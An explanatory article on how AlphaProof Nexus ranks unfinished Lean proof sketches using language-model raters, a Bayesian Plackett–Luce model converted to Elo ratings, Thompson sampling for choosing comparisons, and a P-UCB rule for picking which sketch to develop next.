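# Ranking unfinished proof sketches with language-model raters and Elo ratings

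## What is an unfinished proof sketch, and why does it have no score?

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to search for mathematical proofs. Many recent systems build on large language models, which can write an argument that reads well but contains a subtle error that takes an expert to find. One remedy is to have the model write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a compiler checks every step.

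But a model rarely proves a hard theorem on its first attempt. A working session usually ends with a proof sketch, which is a Lean file that compiles and states the target theorem but may still have steps missing. A long search produces many sketches, some close to a proof and some hopeless, and the system has to choose which one to develop next. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presented AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses other language models to rank the sketches. A statistical model turns the rankings into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players, and the system uses these ratings to choose what to work on.

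### Goals, tactics and sorry

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. People mostly write proofs as a series of tactics, which are short commands that each advance the argument by a step. According to the official Lean language reference, a proof in progress has a list of goals, each consisting of a statement still to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The tactics also build a full record of the argument, called a proof term. A core part of Lean, the kernel, checks this record separately, so a bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message but can't get a false theorem accepted.

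The one deliberate way around all this is the keyword `sorry`, which closes a goal without proving it. The manual for Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder that can stand in for the missing parts of a proof while the rest remains valid code. A gap is a step that `sorry` still fills.

Here is an invented sketch with two gaps. The theorem is that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n.

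```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : (6 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by
  have h2 : (2 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : (3 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Lean starts with a single goal, the theorem itself. The line beginning `have h2` opens a side goal, that 2 divides n³ − n. The `sorry` closes that goal, and later lines can use h2 as a known fact. The next line does the same for 3. The last line calls `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, which actually proves its step, that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. No goals remain, so the file compiles, but the compiler prints a warning, which the *Lean 4 (Meta)programming Cookbook* gives as "declaration uses `sorry`". Lean can also list the axioms the theorem depends on, and that list will include `sorryAx`.

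This is a good sketch. n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even, and one is a multiple of 3. Both gaps take a few minutes to fill.

The compiler gives the same report for the sketch above and for two other drafts of the same theorem: the file compiles and uses `sorry`. The first draft contains only the theorem statement and `sorry`. The second is the sketch above with the 2 in h2 changed to a 4, so that h2 states that 4 divides n³ − n, which is false because n = 2 gives 6. The final step still works, since any number divisible by 4 and 3 is divisible by 6, but nobody can complete this draft because filling its first gap would require proving a false statement.

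### Search that runs on a number

Evolutionary search is normally used when a system has many candidates and a limited budget. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones by varying old ones, and favours the better candidates when choosing which to vary next. To compare candidates, it gives each one a number called its fitness. Before AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind had built two well-known evolutionary systems that used a language model to vary the candidates.

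*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch, the first of these systems, to problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. Its main example was the cap set problem. The points are all lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in a space that wraps around, and the goal is to find the largest set with no three points on a line. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6. FunSearch evolved a small function that gives every point a priority, and a fixed procedure then built a set by adding points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The function's fitness was the size of the resulting set.

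In a typical round, FunSearch drew two programs from its database, favoring short and high-scoring ones, and put them in a prompt in order of score. The language model then wrote the next version. FunSearch ran the new program and stored it with its score unless it crashed, ran out of time or produced an invalid set. To keep the programs varied, FunSearch divided the database into separate "islands". It periodically emptied the worse half of them and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch had a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, larger than any previously found in that dimension.

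*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single short functions to whole files of code. The user marks the regions that the system may rewrite and supplies a function called `evaluate`, which takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the problem is to find a large graph with some property, `evaluate` can run the program, check that the resulting graph has the property and return the graph's size. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to a long list of mathematical problems and calls this evaluator the "fitness function".

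How finely the score is graded matters a good deal. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the standard method had needed 49. The candidates were search programs, and Novikov and colleagues scored each one on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and on the fraction of random starting points from which it got there. So two programs stuck at 49 could still have different scores if one reached 49 more reliably. The program they display was the result of 15 mutations. A chain of edits that long is much easier to build when improvements along the way show up in the score.

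### The checker's two answers

Proofs in Lean look ideal for this kind of search because they are code, a language model can edit them, and a machine evaluates them with complete reliability. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures, each one a theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. For a solution to count, Lean's kernel must accept it, and it may use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, which excludes `sorryAx`. The researchers consider this "binary criterion" a strength because it leaves no room for argument about grading.

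A pass-or-fail score works well for judging a finished proof but is almost useless for steering a search. Suppose a sketch has fitness 1 if the proof is complete and 0 if it compiles with gaps, and files that fail to compile never enter the population. Until the search succeeds, every sketch in the population has fitness 0, so selecting by fitness alone gives each of N sketches the same 1/N chance of being chosen. The search ends as soon as a sketch with fitness 1 appears, so fitness never helps choose between unfinished sketches.

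The cap set problem would have the same trouble if FunSearch's evaluator had reported only whether the set had 512 points. The programs on the way to 512 would all have scored zero, along with the worthless ones. FunSearch works because a cap set of 400 points is valid and scores higher than one of 380. An AlphaEvolve candidate is likewise always a complete program. Novikov and colleagues allow the starting program to be crude but require it to run. Half a proof, by contrast, proves that the theorem would follow if certain other statements were true, rather than proving a weaker version of the theorem. Those statements may be easy to prove, as hard as the original, or false.

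Tsoukalas and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms usually assume a graduated fitness landscape, while the evaluation of formal proofs is inherently binary. Scoring drafts by how few gaps they have would rank the blank draft above, which has one gap, ahead of the good sketch, which has two. More sophisticated scores could be computed from Lean, and they should be discussed separately.

### What AlphaProof Nexus does with a problem

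The input to AlphaProof Nexus is a Lean file that contains the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof. The user adds two kinds of marker to show what the system may change. Between EVOLVE-BLOCK markers, which come from AlphaEvolve, it may write lemmas, definitions and proof steps. EVOLVE-VALUE markers enclose an expression whose value it may change, which is useful when the problem is a question whose answer is unknown. The system may not change anything else, and after each working session a validator checks that the theorem still has its original statement.

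Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with problem 125 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem involves two sets, the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one member from each set have positive lower density, which means roughly that the share of numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. It had been open since 1996. In the input file, the answer is a placeholder inside EVOLVE-VALUE markers.

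The prover, the language-model agent that edits the file, replaced the placeholder with "False" and laid out an argument with four lemmas, all left as gaps. It then called AlphaProof, a separate prover used here as a tool for closing single gaps. Ten minutes later AlphaProof had proved three of the four. The remaining lemma stated that the lower density is zero, which restates the original problem, so the sketch had made no progress on the hard part even though three quarters of its lemmas were proved. The prover then broke that lemma into smaller ones about powers of 3 and powers of 4 that nearly coincide, and about the gaps between sums at those scales. After some further edits, AlphaProof proved all the remaining lemmas.

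AlphaProof is more specialised than the prover that calls it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 3 billion parameters that reads a Lean goal, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the goal is. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and follows the more promising branches. The network learned by trial and error on about 80 million Lean problems, which another model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

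Within AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaProof has a small search budget, typically 400 steps per gap, and three possible results. A proof goes straight into the sketch. A disproof shows that the statement in the gap is false, which is the result one would hope for on the draft with the 4 in it. A failure means only that AlphaProof ran out of budget, which is little evidence about whether the statement is true. Disproofs and failures go back to the prover as text.

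Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents from these parts.

| Agent | AlphaProof as a tool | Shared sketches, raters and Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A, the basic agent | no | no |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D, the full agent | yes | yes |

In the basic agent, several provers work on separate copies of the input file and share nothing. Each prover is a Gemini 3.1 Pro model that works in a loop of sessions called episodes. During an episode, it edits the file, gets the compiler's error messages after every edit and tries again. If gaps remain at the end, it writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and its next episode starts from that file. When one prover finds a complete proof, the others stop. Agent B works the same way, except that its provers can also call AlphaProof. In both agents, each prover continues with its own sketch, so there is no need to choose which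 one to develop.

This problem arises in agents C and D, whose provers share a database of sketches, so one prover can continue another's work. In the full agent, each episode begins with one sketch to improve and two others in the prompt for inspiration. A new sketch enters the database if it compiles and leaves the theorem's statement intact. The database may eventually hold many sketches that Lean's check does not distinguish, and the system must choose which ones to give more of an expensive model's time.

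### Results as of May 2026

Tsoukalas and colleagues used the full agent for open problems. They ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that *Formal Conjectures* contained in early February 2026, and stopped after 3,000 episodes on a problem if it had found no proof. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970. Experts on the team then compared each Lean statement with the original problem. This check was necessary because, for problem 125 and one other, the agent had first proved a version that used "density" in a sense the source had not specified. It later solved the corrected versions too.

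A second set came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which also records conjectures about its sequences. Gemini chose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures. It was told to prefer interesting ones that were not famous and looked suitable for an automated prover. A change of Lean version then removed eight, leaving 492. Because a model had also translated the conjectures into Lean, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. It proved 44 of the 492 conjectures.

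That is a success rate of about 2.5 percent on the Erdős problems and 9 percent on the OEIS conjectures as of May 2026. By that autumn, 17 of the 100 open conjectures in a fixed test set from Firsching and colleagues counted as solved, though three of those turned out to have been settled already in the literature. Lean proofs had also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The nine Erdős proofs are little evidence of the value of ranking sketches, because the basic agent, which does no ranking, later solved the same nine. Any advantage from ranking therefore has to be in the cost.

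### Comparison in place of measurement

For agents C and D, Tsoukalas and colleagues propose comparing sketches with each other instead of measuring each one. A rater, which is a cheaper model (Gemini 3.0 Flash), ranks seven sketches at a time from best to worst, following written instructions about strategy, soundness and the quality of the gaps. Each call to the rater is a match. A statistical model then uses the results of many matches to assign each sketch an Elo rating, which replaces fitness.

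In AlphaEvolve, users could already have a language model score programs for qualities such as simplicity, as an optional addition to a measured score. In AlphaProof Nexus, the sketches have no measured score, so selection depends entirely on the raters' assessments.

Of the three drafts about n³ − n, a reader who knows some arithmetic would rank the sketch with h2 and h3 first and the false draft, which has the 4 in it, last or near last. A hastier reader might not try n = 2, and would then rate the false draft as highly as the good one, since they differ by a single character. Lean would never accept a completed proof built on the false draft, so the mistake could not produce a false theorem, but the provers could spend a long time on a sketch that cannot be completed.

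## How do rankings become Elo ratings?

Each match ranks up to seven sketches, but the database can grow to hundreds or thousands. Most pairs of sketches never appear in the same match, and a rater can put the same pair in opposite orders on two different calls. Tsoukalas and colleagues turn these results into one number per sketch with a statistical model closely related to the chess rating system.

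### Ratings in chess

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his system for chess players. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the international federation in 1970. Every player has a rating, R, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score for a game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For player A against player B, the expected score is

```text
E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
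```

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 0.76.

After the game, each rating moves towards the result. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the magazine *Chance*, describes an update that depends on the old rating, the expected score and a positive constant K. If S_A is the actual score, the update is

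```text
new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)
```

Suppose K is 20 and a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains about 15 points. If the higher-rated player had won, they would have gained about 5.

AlphaProof Nexus doesn't use the chess update rule. It fits a statistical model to all the match results together and puts the resulting ratings on the chess scale. The chess rule keeps only the current ratings, so the same games in a different order can leave the players with different ratings. Old results gradually lose their influence, which suits human players because their strength changes over the years. A sketch doesn't change. When a prover edits one, the result enters the database as a new sketch, so early and late matches are equally informative about the old one. The simple chess rule also doesn't record how uncertain a rating is,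 which AlphaProof Nexus needs for choosing which sketches to compare next.

### From pairs to rankings

The usual model for comparisons between two things is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first described it in 1928, in a work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry discovered it independently in 1952. Each competitor i has a strength λᵢ, which is a positive number, and

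```text
P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)
```

A sketch of strength 6 therefore beats one of strength 3 two times out of three.

The Bradley–Terry formula is Elo's formula in other units. If competitor i's rating Rᵢ is a constant plus 400 log₁₀ λᵢ, then λⱼ/λᵢ = 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry fraction by λᵢ gives 1/(1 + λⱼ/λᵢ) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)), which is the expected score in chess. The constant cancels, so only differences between ratings affect the probabilities.

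| Rating difference | Ratio of strengths | Chance that the higher-rated sketch wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.26 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.91 |

A rater in AlphaProof Nexus ranks seven sketches at once, so the system needs a model of whole rankings. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places from the top down. Each place goes to one of the remaining candidates with a probability proportional to its strength. For a ranking of n sketches, where λ₁ is the strength of the sketch in first place, λ₂ that of the sketch in second place and so on,

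```text
P(ranking) =      λ₁              λ₂                   λₙ₋₁
             ───────────── × ───────────── × … × ─────────────
             λ₁ + … + λₙ     λ₂ + … + λₙ          λₙ₋₁ + λₙ
```

The last place adds no factor because only one sketch is left to fill it. With two sketches, the formula is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

If three sketches A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1, A comes first with probability 6/10, and B then beats C for second place with probability 3/4. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.45, while the reverse order has probability 1/10 × 3/9, or about 0.03. The probabilities of the three orders in which A is ahead of B add up to 2/3, which is also the chance that A would beat B in a match without C.

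*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) describes each Bradley–Terry comparison as a race. The finishing time of a competitor of strength λ is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and the lowest time wins. With more than two competitors, the finishing order follows the Plackett–Luce model. Adding a third competitor doesn't change the times of the first two, so it can't change which of them is likely to finish first.

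Splitting a ranking of seven sketches into its 21 pairs and treating each pair as an independent game would overstate the evidence. If all seven sketches are equally strong, the Plackett–Luce model gives each of the 5,040 possible orders the same probability. Twenty-one independent games between equally strong sketches would have more than two million equally likely outcomes, most of which don't correspond to any ranking because they contain loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

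### Starting assumptions about strength

The system has to infer the strengths from the rankings. One option is maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the observed rankings as probable as possible. This works badly when some competitors have few results. Caron and Doucet demonstrate the problem with the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, in which 87 drivers competed in 36 races with 43 drivers each. Four drivers came last in every race they entered. For these drivers, a strength closer to zero always fits better, so maximum likelihood has no finite answer on a logarithmic scale, and an earlier analysis had to leave them out.

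A driver named P. Jones entered one race and finished fourth. M. Martin entered all 36 races and finished about 12th on average. Maximum likelihood estimates, converted to Elo points, put Jones about 476 points above a driver of average strength and Martin about 116 points above.

Caron and Doucet used a Bayesian method instead. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each strength is before any results come in. Combining the prior with the rankings gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each strength is afterwards. With their prior, Jones's estimate fell to about 19 points above average, with a standard deviation of about 83, while Martin's was about 137, with a standard deviation of about 30. Jones's lower estimate is appropriate because one good race is weak evidence of strength. A search for proofs also has many sketches with little evidence,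 because every new sketch starts with no matches.

AlphaProof Nexus also uses a Bayesian method, with a prior in two layers:

```text
λ given r  ~  Gamma(1, r)
r          ~  Gamma(1, 1)
```

The gamma distribution is a standard family of distributions over positive numbers. Gamma(a, b) has mean a/b and is the exponential distribution when a is 1. Each sketch has its own r. A small r makes a large strength likely, and because r is uncertain, the prior gives more probability to exceptional sketches than a single gamma distribution would.

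Averaged over r, the probability that a strength exceeds x is 1/(1 + x), so before any matches a sketch has an even chance of a strength above 1 and a 1 in 11 chance of a strength above 10. Under a plain Gamma(1, 1) prior, the latter chance would be about 1 in 22,000. Giving large strengths a higher probability seems sensible for proof search, where most sketches may be of little use and a few may be very good. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the exact settings to matter relatively little. That should hold for sketches with many matches, but the settings can matter a good deal for new ones.

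Every sketch starts with the same prior distribution, even one that differs by only one line from a highly rated parent, so raters have to establish each sketch's strength from scratch.

### The Gibbs sampler

No simple formula gives the posterior distribution, because every factor in the Plackett–Luce formula combines several strengths in its denominator. AlphaProof Nexus therefore approximates it with many random draws, using Gibbs sampling. This method starts with arbitrary values for all the unknowns and redraws them in turn, each from its distribution given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the values behave like draws from the posterior.

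Caron and Doucet made each of these draws easy by adding the waiting times from the race to the list of unknowns. A waiting time is the interval between one finisher and the next. Combined with the prior in AlphaProof Nexus, each round has three steps:

1. For every place except the last in every ranking, draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution. Its rate is the total strength of the sketches that have not yet finished.
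2. For each sketch, draw a new strength from Gamma(1 + w, r + T). Here w is the number of matches in which the sketch did not come last, and T is the total waiting time that passed while it was still in the race.
3. For each sketch, draw a new r from Gamma(2, 1 + λ).

The third step follows from the second layer of the prior, which Caron and Doucet's version does not have.

Suppose a single match has ranked A above B above C, and that every λ and every r starts at 1. The first waiting time comes from an exponential distribution with rate 3, so its mean is 1/3. The second has rate 2 and mean 1/2. If both draws happen to equal their means, A was in the race for a time of 1/3, and B and C for 5/6. The new strengths then come from these distributions:

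| Sketch | Distribution of the new strength | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gamma(2, 1.33) | 1.50 |
| B | Gamma(2, 1.83) | 1.09 |
| C | Gamma(1, 1.83) | 0.55 |

A has the highest mean because it left the race early. C has the lowest because it came last, so its w is zero. The draws vary widely around these means, so after one match C will often get a larger value than A. With more matches the distributions become narrower, and this happens less often.

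AlphaProof Nexus discards the first 200 rounds (the burn-in) because they still depend on the arbitrary starting values, and keeps the next 1,000. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose these numbers after an experiment with synthetic data. In Caron and Doucet's tests on simulated rankings of four competitors, their sampler explored the possible strengths much more efficiently than an earlier method when there were few rankings. This is useful early in a search, when there have been few matches.

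There is also some evidence that the Bayesian approach predicts results better. Caron and Doucet fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows draws to 95 months of chess games, then predicted the next five months. The data covered 8,631 players and 65,053 games. A prior that discouraged extreme strength estimates improved the predictions, and averaging over posterior samples improved them further. Chess results are a fairly objective test, but the only results in AlphaProof Nexus are the raters' rankings. A good fit there would mean that the model predicts which sketch raters will prefer, which may not be the one closest to a proof.

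### When a rater declares a tie

Raters can mark sketches as tied with an equals sign, and occasionally do. The basic Plackett–Luce model does not allow ties. Some extensions do, including one in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022), but AlphaProof Nexus keeps the basic model and breaks each tie by sampling an order from it. If two tied sketches have strengths 6 and 3, the first is ranked higher with probability 2/3.

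In chess, by contrast, a draw between a stronger and a weaker player moves their ratings closer together, because the stronger player was expected to score more than half a point. In AlphaProof Nexus, the random order of tied sketches is drawn according to the strengths the model has already estimated, so on average a tie leaves the difference between the two sketches about the same. This loses some information, since a rater who declares a tie has judged the sketches to be about equally good. If ties are only occasional, as Tsoukalas and colleagues report, the loss is probably small.

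### From strengths to ratings

The last step is to average the 1,000 draws of a sketch's strength and convert the result:

```text
Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(mean strength)
```

A mean strength of 1 gives a rating of 1200, and a mean strength of 10 gives 1600.

Tsoukalas and colleagues give an example with three sketches rated 1520, 1505 and 1480. Reversing the formula gives the top sketch a strength of 10^((1520 − 1200)/400) = 10^0.8, or about 6.31. The other two have strengths of about 5.79 and 5.01.

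The top sketch then beats the bottom one with probability 6.31/(6.31 + 5.01), or about 0.56. For the exact order 1520, 1505, 1480, the top sketch has to come first out of three and the middle one has to beat the bottom one:

```text
6.31 / (6.31 + 5.79 + 5.01) × 5.79 / (5.79 + 5.01) ≈ 0.37 × 0.54 ≈ 0.20
```

A rater who ranked these three sketches again would be expected to produce the same order only about one time in five. The reverse order has probability 0.14, and each of the six possible orders would have probability 0.17 if the sketches were equally strong. The ratings therefore separate the sketches less clearly than someone used to chess ratings might think.

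The number 1200 has no mathematical meaning of its own. Multiplying every strength by 10 would raise every rating by 400 points but leave all the ranking probabilities unchanged. Caron and Doucet point out that the results therefore can't determine the overall scale, which only the prior sets. A sketch rated 1500 on one problem isn't necessarily closer to a proof than a sketch rated 1400 on another, because some sketches would have high ratings even if every sketch for that problem were hopeless.

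The formula averages the strengths before taking the logarithm, but the posterior average strength is infinite for a sketch that has never ranked below another. The prior gives very large strengths a small probability, but that probability shrinks too slowly as strength increases for the average to be finite. A first defeat makes very large strengths much less plausible, which makes the posterior average finite. For an undefeated sketch, the average of 1,000 draws is still finite, but a few huge draws can dominate it, and it can change sharply from one fit to the next. Applied to a sketch with no matches, the formula would typically give a rating roughly 300 points above 1200, even though half of the prior probability lies below 1200.

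Caron and Doucet's prior pulled the one-race driver down towards the average, but this combination of prior and formula favors newcomers. That may do little harm in a search, because a newcomer with a high rating is likely to attract attention, and a few matches should bring its rating down if it is weak.

### Choosing the next match

Raters run continuously alongside the provers, and each call costs money. Choosing seven sketches at random would waste many calls on sketches that are almost certainly bad, but always choosing the seven with the highest ratings would leave new sketches with too few comparisons to be judged fairly. AlphaProof Nexus uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, to balance choosing highly rated sketches with testing new ones.

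The system draws one strength for every sketch from the posterior distribution and gives a place in the match to the sketch with the largest value. It does this seven times with fresh draws. A sketch with a high and well-established strength wins many of the draws. A sketch about which little is known also wins sometimes, because its draws vary widely. Successive rounds of the Gibbs sampler are similar, so the system takes these draws only from every 25th round.

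The same sketch can win more than one of the seven draws. The system removes the duplicates and fills the empty places with the sketches whose strengths are most uncertain, as measured by posterior variance.

Suppose the best established sketch has a strength very close to 6, one new sketch has no matches yet, and all the others are well tested and weaker. The new sketch's draw exceeds 6 with probability 1/(1 + 6), or one in seven, so it has about a 66 percent chance of winning at least one of seven draws. The seven draws can select at most two different sketches, so at least five of the places go to the sketches with the highest variance. The more certain it is which sketch is strongest, the more places in each match go to the uncertain ones.

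The rule uses the variance of a sketch's strength, not of its rating. If two sketches have equally uncertain ratings but one is twice as strong, the variance of its strength is about four times as large. The rule therefore favours uncertain sketches that might be very good over equally uncertain ones that are probably poor.

### Dueling bandits

Researchers have long studied how to choose which things to compare when each comparison takes resources and is unreliable. This work grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. The player has to divide turns between machines that have paid well so far and machines that might turn out to be better. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues considered the case where the player learns only which of two arms won a comparison. Their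 examples included the taste of food and the usefulness of search results, which, like the quality of unfinished proofs, have no natural scale but are easy to compare.

The usual measure of failure in this field is regret, which grows at each comparison according to how likely the best arm would have been to beat the arms chosen. Yue and colleagues showed that a good method compares a few arms many times and drops most of the others after a small number of comparisons.

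Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, chose both arms by Thompson sampling, with a separate set of random draws for each. They also needed rules to exclude arms that were probably not the best. In their example, arm 1 beats every other arm with probability 0.501, while arm 2 loses narrowly to arm 1 but beats all the rest every time. Without the extra rules, the method could keep choosing arm 2 for a long time. This case can't occur under the Plackett–Luce model, because if arm 1 is stronger than arm 2, it also has a better chance against every other arm. AlphaProof Nexus can therefore use a simpler procedure, as long as the raters' preferences roughly follow the model.

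In *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) describe the method closest to the one AlphaProof Nexus uses. It compares several arms at once and chooses each with a separate Thompson draw. They proved that, under certain conditions, the choices converge on the best arm, which then fills every place in a comparison. This is ideal for minimising regret, since a search engine that has found its best ranking method should show users nothing else. But as Wu and Liu note, comparing an arm with itself gives no information. In AlphaProof Nexus, it would waste a call to a rater, which explains why the system replaces duplicates.

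Ranking sketches better fits the setting that Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, call "pure exploration", where every comparison counts equally and the aim is to identify the best arm, or a ranking of the arms, quickly and reliably. Regret is the wrong measure here because no user suffers when a rater reads a bad sketch.

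None of the mathematical guarantees carries over directly. Wu and Liu's analysis assumes a fixed set of arms, while the provers keep adding new sketches. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *DUEL-EVOLVE* with a related method for improving a language model's answers, and also had to rely on approximations. The regret bound that Sui and colleagues proved for independent arms also grows in proportion to the number of arms, since each arm needs at least one trial. For large sets, they proposed a version in which a result for one arm also changes the estimates for similar arms. AlphaProof Nexus does not link sketches this way, although many are edited copies of one another, so raters may spend much of their effort repeatedly judging nearly identical sketches.

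## How do the ratings decide which sketch is worked on next?

In the full agent, the Elo ratings largely determine which sketch a prover gets at the start of an episode. They also appear in the prover's prompt.

### One episode of the full agent

A program called the controller starts each episode by choosing the parent (the sketch to improve) and the two inspiration sketches. It then assembles a prompt containing the formal problem, the parent's Lean code and its plan in ordinary language, the earlier attempts with their ratings, and feedback from AlphaProof's attempts at their gaps. The prover has instructions to work out where those attempts failed, never to use a single `sorry` for several steps of reasoning, and never to assert anything false.

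The controller also adds instructions at random, a technique Tsoukalas and colleagues took from AlphaEvolve. Their examples are "decompose unsolved goals", "combine ideas from prior attempts" and "try a completely new approach". Two provers that start from the same parent may therefore try quite different approaches.

The prover then edits the file, making at most 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof in an episode. At the end, the system checks that the file compiles and that the theorem statement hasn't changed. It then sends all remaining gaps to AlphaProof, including any the prover has already tried. If AlphaProof closes them all, the finished proof goes to a final validator. Otherwise the new sketch enters the database, along with AlphaProof's feedback on each gap. The parent sketch also stays in the database, so it isn't lost if the edits make it worse.

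A new sketch enters the database before any rater has read it, and the provers don't wait for its rating to stabilize, so the controller may choose a parent sketch that has had very few matches.

In the example prompt for Erdős problem 125, the sketches have ratings of 1505, 1480 and 1520. A prover could use these ratings to decide which sketch to borrow from, but it shouldn't rely on them heavily, because they are so close that another match could easily reverse the order. It is also unclear whether showing the ratings helps. The comparison of the four agents doesn't isolate their effect, because the agents that have ratings in the prompt also share sketches and use the ratings to choose parents.

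### The goal cache

Provers working on the same theorem often need the same intermediate facts. To avoid repeating AlphaProof searches, the full agent keeps a cache of gaps that AlphaProof has proved or disproved in any sketch. For each gap, the system computes a fingerprint from the exact Lean goal and the assumptions available at that point. If the fingerprint is already in the cache, the system reuses the stored result. Otherwise, AlphaProof attempts the gap and the system caches the result.

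In the example about n³ − n, suppose one prover leaves the gap that 2 divides n³ − n, and AlphaProof proves it. Any later sketch with the same gap and the same assumptions gets the proof immediately. Similarly, once AlphaProof has shown that 4 does not always divide n³ − n, the next prover to write that gap can learn that it is false without a new search.

But the match has to be exact. In the original sketch, the gap about divisibility by 3 comes after h2, so h2 is among its assumptions. If another prover states the two facts in the opposite order, its gap about divisibility by 3 doesn't include h2 as an assumption and gets a different fingerprint. The system then treats it as a new problem, even though the proof doesn't need h2. The provers have instructions to remove irrelevant assumptions before using `sorry`, which should make matches more common.

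The cache also keeps some of the work from sketches that the controller never picks again. A sketch with a hopeless overall plan may still contain a useful lemma, and a better sketch can reuse that lemma's proof if its prover states the lemma in the same form.

### The selection rule

To choose a parent, the controller first discards all but the 64 sketches with the highest ratings. It rescales the ratings of those 64 to values between 0 and 1, called q, and gives each sketch a score:

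```text
score = q + c × √(total visits) / (visits to this sketch + 1)
```

The controller chooses the sketch with the highest score, a rule Tsoukalas and colleagues call P-UCB, for "Predictor + Upper Confidence Bound". Each time the controller selects a sketch counts as one visit, and the total number of visits covers only the 64 sketches on the shortlist. The constant c is 0.2.

The first term rewards a high rating and the second is a bonus for sketches that have had little attention. Suppose the shortlist has had 100 visits in total, so that the bonus is 0.2 × 10 = 2, divided by the sketch's own visits plus one. Three of the sketches might look like this:

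| Sketch | q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The controller chooses B, although A has the highest rating. B's score then drops to about 1.17, while A's stays at about 1.20. If the ratings don't change and no other sketch scores higher, the controller chooses A next. C has a low rating and has already had 19 visits, so it is unlikely to get another soon.

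The bonus is very large for a sketch with no visits. At 100 total visits it is 2, twice the largest possible difference in q. Once the total exceeds 100, every unvisited sketch on the shortlist scores higher than every visited one, whatever their ratings. (With N total visits, an unvisited sketch scores at least 0.2√N, and a visited one scores at most 1 + 0.1√N.) Since the rating formula also favours new sketches, they may often reach the shortlist and get a visit before the raters have properly assessed them.

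Ratings have much more influence on later visits. Suppose the same 64 sketches stayed on the shortlist for 3,000 visits, with their values of q spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best sketch would get about 570 of the visits, one in the middle about 20 and the lowest about 10. A real search would be less stable because new sketches keep arriving and ratings change.

A larger c would spread the visits more evenly. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) tested different values in a related search, which chose machine-learning algorithms and their settings for 10 datasets. The search settled on one option too early when the constant was small and was slow to refine good options when it was large. Intermediate values generally worked well. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose both the value of 0.2 and the limit of 64 based on the performance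 they observed.

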